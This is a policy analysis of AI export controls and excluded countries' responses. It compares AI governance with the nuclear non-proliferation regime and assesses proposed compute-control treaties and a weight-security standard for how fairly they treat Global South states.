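The European Union objected to the Diffusion Rule on the day of its publication, and Indian analysts have since pressed for guaranteed access to American models. *Securing Access to Frontier AI* (Chaudhuri, 2026) proposed a "trusted corridor" between India and the United States in May, a month before the June directive shut Indians out. Poorer countries also complain, but mostly about how little computing power they have. Mail & Guardian's *Geopolitical realignment and the Global South AI divide* (2026) reports that only 32 countries host advanced data centres, and that Africa and Latin America together control less than 3% of the world's computing capacity. Lifting every American export control would do little to change this, since most of these countries are already allowed to buy the chips but cannot afford them. So far, capable outsiders have led the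 objections to particular controls, with the exception of Malaysia, which kept quiet.

China is the main test of the effects of denial. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, almost four years after the first chip controls. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the controls accomplished little or the gap would have closed without them. China has replaced American models more successfully than American chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thought an independent Chinese chip industry was years if not decades away, and the effort Chinese developers put into renting American chips in Southeast Asia suggests that they still need them.

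Other countries' substitutes depend on the supplier they are meant to replace. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a supercomputer that the Emirates agreed to build in India with Emirati money and American chips, under Indian data rules. It also cites one research centre's finding that Nvidia supplied the processors for 52% of the national AI infrastructure projects the centre tracked. India's space agency likewise flew Russian engines while it learned to build its own. The reliance on American chips looks like an early stage of substitution, but it could also become a lasting dependence.

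There is less evidence on exceptions. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June directive. The directive ended that access before excluded countries had much time to resent it. The Diffusion Rule is a better test, and the EU did complain about it on behalf of its members just below the top tier. Brazil and Malaysia could make a similar argument about the Emirates' favourable licence terms.

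There is no AI treaty to leave, so the prediction about refusing duties has only indirect support. In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed a declaration at the AI summit in New Delhi, which 9DASHLINE's *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility* describes as non-binding and unenforceable. India also abstained on a UN resolution about human control of nuclear weapons in the age of AI. South Asia Monitor's *Human Control and India's Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* interprets the abstention to mean that India supports the aim but is concerned about "codifying asymmetric obligations". Brazil takes much the same position on the Additional Protocol. ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, describes India as trying to shape norms on access without committing to a binding regime.

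Rival forums have appeared fastest. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts two "Groups of Friends" at the United Nations, one of about 70 states led by the United States and Morocco and one of about 80 led by China and Zambia. Countries outside the frontier have also changed an existing forum. A Carnegie Endowment review traces the AI summits from Bletchley Park in 2023, which focused on the existential risk of frontier models, to New Delhi, which focused on adoption and development. At the September 2026 summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, also held in New Delhi, South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, proposed that the group set up its own mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, according to ITWeb's *Balancing the AI revolution*. If BRICS builds it, its members would no longer have to rely on American and British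 testers. But forums are easy to join, and India belongs to American-led ones too.

Rival countries have not yet tried inspecting each other's AI. The British and American AI safety institutes agreed in 2024 to test a model jointly and consider exchanging staff, but their countries are allies. Belfield recalls that the American drug industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because it feared losing trade secrets, and AI companies have as much to protect. The closest parallel to Argentina and Brazil may be Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, rivals that both import American chips and could get export licences more easily by letting each other check that the chips are still there.

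### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Many people compare AI to nuclear technology. Narendra Modi did so at the February summit because both can destroy or do good (Oman Observer, *At AI Summit, India tries to find a way*). Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, since learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. Five differences between the two technologies change the predictions.

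A uranium inspector can detect theft because less uranium remains. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector who finds every file intact has learned almost nothing about whether the model was stolen. Belfield, citing a study by the research organisation RAND, reports that in 2024 no AI company met the third of its five security levels, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. A rival can also imitate a model without stealing it, by training a weaker model on the stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Theft and imitation both shorten the time before a rival that has been denied the technology has a substitute. They also make mutual inspection harder, because inspectors can count chips but have no way to count copies of a model.

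Many Chinese models are open, so Finke's seven-month gap between American and Chinese models roughly indicates how long an excluded company waits for a comparable model it can download. The wait for an open model could be longer, because the figure compares countries. American pressure on Russia, by comparison, delayed India's cryogenic engine by up to twelve years. A short wait weakens the predictions about objections and substitutes, because an excluded state loses less. It strengthens the predictions about refusing duties and joining rival forums, because a government that can turn to Chinese models has less to fear from Washington. Chatham House describes many countries as choosing between closed American systems and open Chinese ones.

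The wait may not stay short. Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives the "frontier premium". If that gap grows while progress is fast, they expect Washington to restrict access more aggressively and the world to divide into "AI haves and have-nots". Even a seven-month wait matters to a bank whose attackers have a better model.

Frontier models belong to companies that want customers, whereas nuclear warheads all belong to governments. Nvidia and Microsoft both campaigned against the Diffusion Rule. Such lobbying makes long-term denial of access less likely, and it makes exceptions more likely because each company argues for its own markets. France's nuclear industry had similar interests in the 1970s, so AI differs from the nuclear case only in degree.

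AI has no agreed class of holders like the one the NPT defines by its 1967 cutoff date. Without one, a government will find it harder to complain of unequal legal status and easier to complain of selective exceptions, since each licence looks like a favour. This strengthens the prediction about exceptions. The comparison between refusing to join a regime and leaving one cannot be tested for AI until there is a regime to leave.

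An agreed class may be a long way off. Hatz summarises a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that contrasts the NPT with the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected that plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The superpowers agreed on the NPT only once each could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. The United States and China have no such shared position on AI.

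Most foreign users rent frontier models, and the June directive ended their access to Anthropic's newest models overnight. Winter-Levy and his co-authors say the administration also appeared to force OpenAI to limit access to its newest model at about the same time. The risk of being cut off gives capable outsiders more reason to object and to build substitutes. It also weakens the prediction that outsiders will refuse new duties. Brazil could refuse the Additional Protocol because suppliers accepted its existing inspections, but a government whose banks depend on an American model might have to accept a new condition the same day.

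### Who would hold what under the proposed agreements

Several researchers have designed agreements that would limit who may buy frontier chips or train frontier models. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, which he calls a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "Compute Pause Button", chip controls that would let governments stop training runs above a threshold. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears that AI far more capable than people would cause human extinction. Finke examines how an agreement signed by NATO's members and China might end.

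| Proposal | Who may hold | Who inspects whom | What outsiders receive | Charges it invites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | States that comply with an international AI agency's safeguards may import the newest chips in bulk | The agency monitors members and may audit their largest data centres | A route to compliance, but no bulk purchases until then | Unequal burden, exclusion from rule-making, denial of peaceful use |
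| Compute Pause Button | Licensed operators may run large clusters; nobody may train above the threshold | Auditors check chip registries, supply chains and usage logs | The chips that quotas and export controls allow | Exclusion from rule-making, selective exception |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Members only, with larger chip clusters in declared facilities | American and Chinese inspectors approve medium-sized training runs everywhere | Non-members get no AI chips; members' purchases are presumed acceptable | All except selective exception, by design |
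| NATO–China agreement | Every signatory, under the same cap on training | Signatories rely largely on each other's concern for reputation | Pressure to sign | Exclusion from rule-making |

Belfield anticipates the comparison with the NPT. He accepts that critics may see his agreement as an unfair divide and an arrogant overreach, and that large importers such as Saudi Arabia and the Emirates might resent it. He replies that existing export controls already deny China advanced chips, while his agreement would let any state regain access by proving that it complies. This is a good answer to importers, but it does less to answer the charge of unequal burden, because the penalty is a ban on imports. The United States makes its own chips with a few allies, so an American breach would be much harder to punish than a Brazilian one.

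Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models in a joint project modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which has three tiers of partner. He ranks this project as more legitimate than private or purely national ones. None of the three options includes Brazil or India, so the ranking is little evidence of how legitimate those countries would find the joint project.

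The Compute Pause Button applies the same threshold to everyone, so on paper it creates no privileged class. Whether it is fair in practice depends largely on who issues the licences. Belfield describes chips that slow down or stop unless a cryptographically signed certificate is regularly renewed. If the US government signed the certificates, it could switch off a data centre in Jakarta as quickly as Anthropic switched off its models in June. A fairer design is possible, because the chips can require approval from several parties at once. Giving Indonesia one of the keys would answer much of its complaint, but it would also give Indonesia a veto that the other key-holders might not want it to have.

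The draft treaty is the most detailed proposal and the most unequal. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly below what a near-frontier model needed in mid-2025. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be present and approve in writing. A Brazilian university would need permission from two foreign governments, and an American university from its own government and one foreign one. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would set policy by consensus, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

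Scher and colleagues answer that these two countries lead in AI, that no agreement can work without them, and that a small council can react quickly. Other states could join the council later. They also exempt uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, and say that owners of small clusters could keep using their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. These replies explain why the two powers must be on the council, but not why only they should have a veto. The draft's commentary compares the council to the IAEA's board, which governs nuclear inspections. That board has 35 members and no vetoes, so the permanent members of the UN Security Council are a closer match.

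A uniform ban on new training also favours whoever trained first, just as India said the nuclear test ban favoured states that had already tested. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above their limit, and the treaty would let people keep using them. Many have published weights, so an Indian company could use those too. The closed models would remain with the companies that own them, and nobody else could lawfully train an equivalent.

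Finke would set the limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would say when members could safely relax them. A time limit would give weaker signatories some leverage at renewal, which the NPT's non-nuclear members gave up in 1995. The withdrawal clause he recommends is less generous to outsiders. It requires four months' notice, about the time the fastest builder has needed for a frontier data centre, so that signatories can stay ahead of a non-signatory that starts to catch up.

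Finke also explains that governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger to their own people. The case for each of these proposals depends on a similar belief about AI. A Kenyan government that thinks an unsafe model trained in Texas could kill Kenyans may accept a council without a Kenyan seat, much as Denmark could accept the NPT to keep West Germany non-nuclear. A government that sees AI only as an expensive American product will regard the council as a cartel.

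### Can a club of capable states do the job?

Hatz summarises a standard criticism of agreements among technologically advanced states, which is that they risk creating or deepening a global hierarchy, as critics say the nuclear regime did. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that controls built into hardware could leave the Global South with a verification system it "can use but cannot govern". *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) raises a practical objection, arguing that a regime has to be global to be effective, partly because bad actors can move.

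Belfield argues that the AI chip supply chain is small enough for a few states to control. Between 6 and 59 companies make each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, but many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He also thinks members would refuse to supply a country that set itself up as a lightly regulated "compute haven".

The chip makers' position is stronger than the nuclear suppliers' was, since India could always find someone to sell it fuel for Tarapur. But it weakens as the computation needed to reach a given ability falls, by about threefold a year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years. To keep controlling it, the club would have to cover ever smaller clusters in ever more countries, imposing more duties on states that had no part in writing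 the rules. The nuclear record suggests that many would refuse. A club may be the fastest way to begin, but it would need a wider membership within a few years.

### A worked example: a security standard open to everyone

Governments could agree to let any facility in any country store the weights of a frontier model if it meets a published security standard, such as the fourth of RAND's five levels. The rule would name no country and have no cut-off date. It would address a real danger, theft, and a state could qualify through its own efforts, which the NPT's 1967 cut-off made impossible.

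Cost is the first difficulty. Most of the spending on guards, dedicated hardware, vetted staff and audits would not shrink with the size of the facility. If compliance cost $200 million, an invented figure, a developer with a $10 billion cluster would pay an extra 2%. A Brazilian company running one model for local banks on 1,000 H100s, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, would pay more than six times the value of its chips. Low-income countries have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes 'democratic diffusion' of technology*, so most of them have no facility to upgrade.

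The starting date is harder to set fairly. If leading companies still fall short of the standard when the rule begins, governments will probably give them time to comply, perhaps three years. A developer in Bengaluru that finished its first frontier model after the rule began would have to comply from the first day, so the grace period would work much like the NPT's 1967 cutoff. Giving every new holder three years would be fairer, but it would leave each new copy exposed for that long. Giving no one extra time would be fair and safe, but the current leaders would never agree to it because they would have to take their best models offline.

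The rule could spread the burden of inspection more evenly than the NPT does, provided the same inspectors visited California and São Paulo. If American officials did all the certifying, Brazil would object, as it has to other one-sided inspections.

Even a certified facility might never receive any frontier weights. The rule would let a Brazilian company store them, but it would not oblige OpenAI to license them or the US government to permit their export. Article IV of the NPT has the same gap, since it recognizes a right to peaceful nuclear energy but does not oblige any particular supplier to export the technology. A capable state that had paid for the facility and was then refused the weights would have a stronger grievance than before.

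Governments could reduce the cost by sharing a facility. Ten of them would pay $20 million each, and could staff it with each other's nationals, as Argentina and Brazil do with their nuclear inspectors. Outside money could also help. Belfield mentions a French proposal for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI, which would pay for two or three such facilities at the assumed price. But most governments want to use a frontier model rather than guard one, so a binding promise of continued service would be worth more to them than the right to build such a facility.
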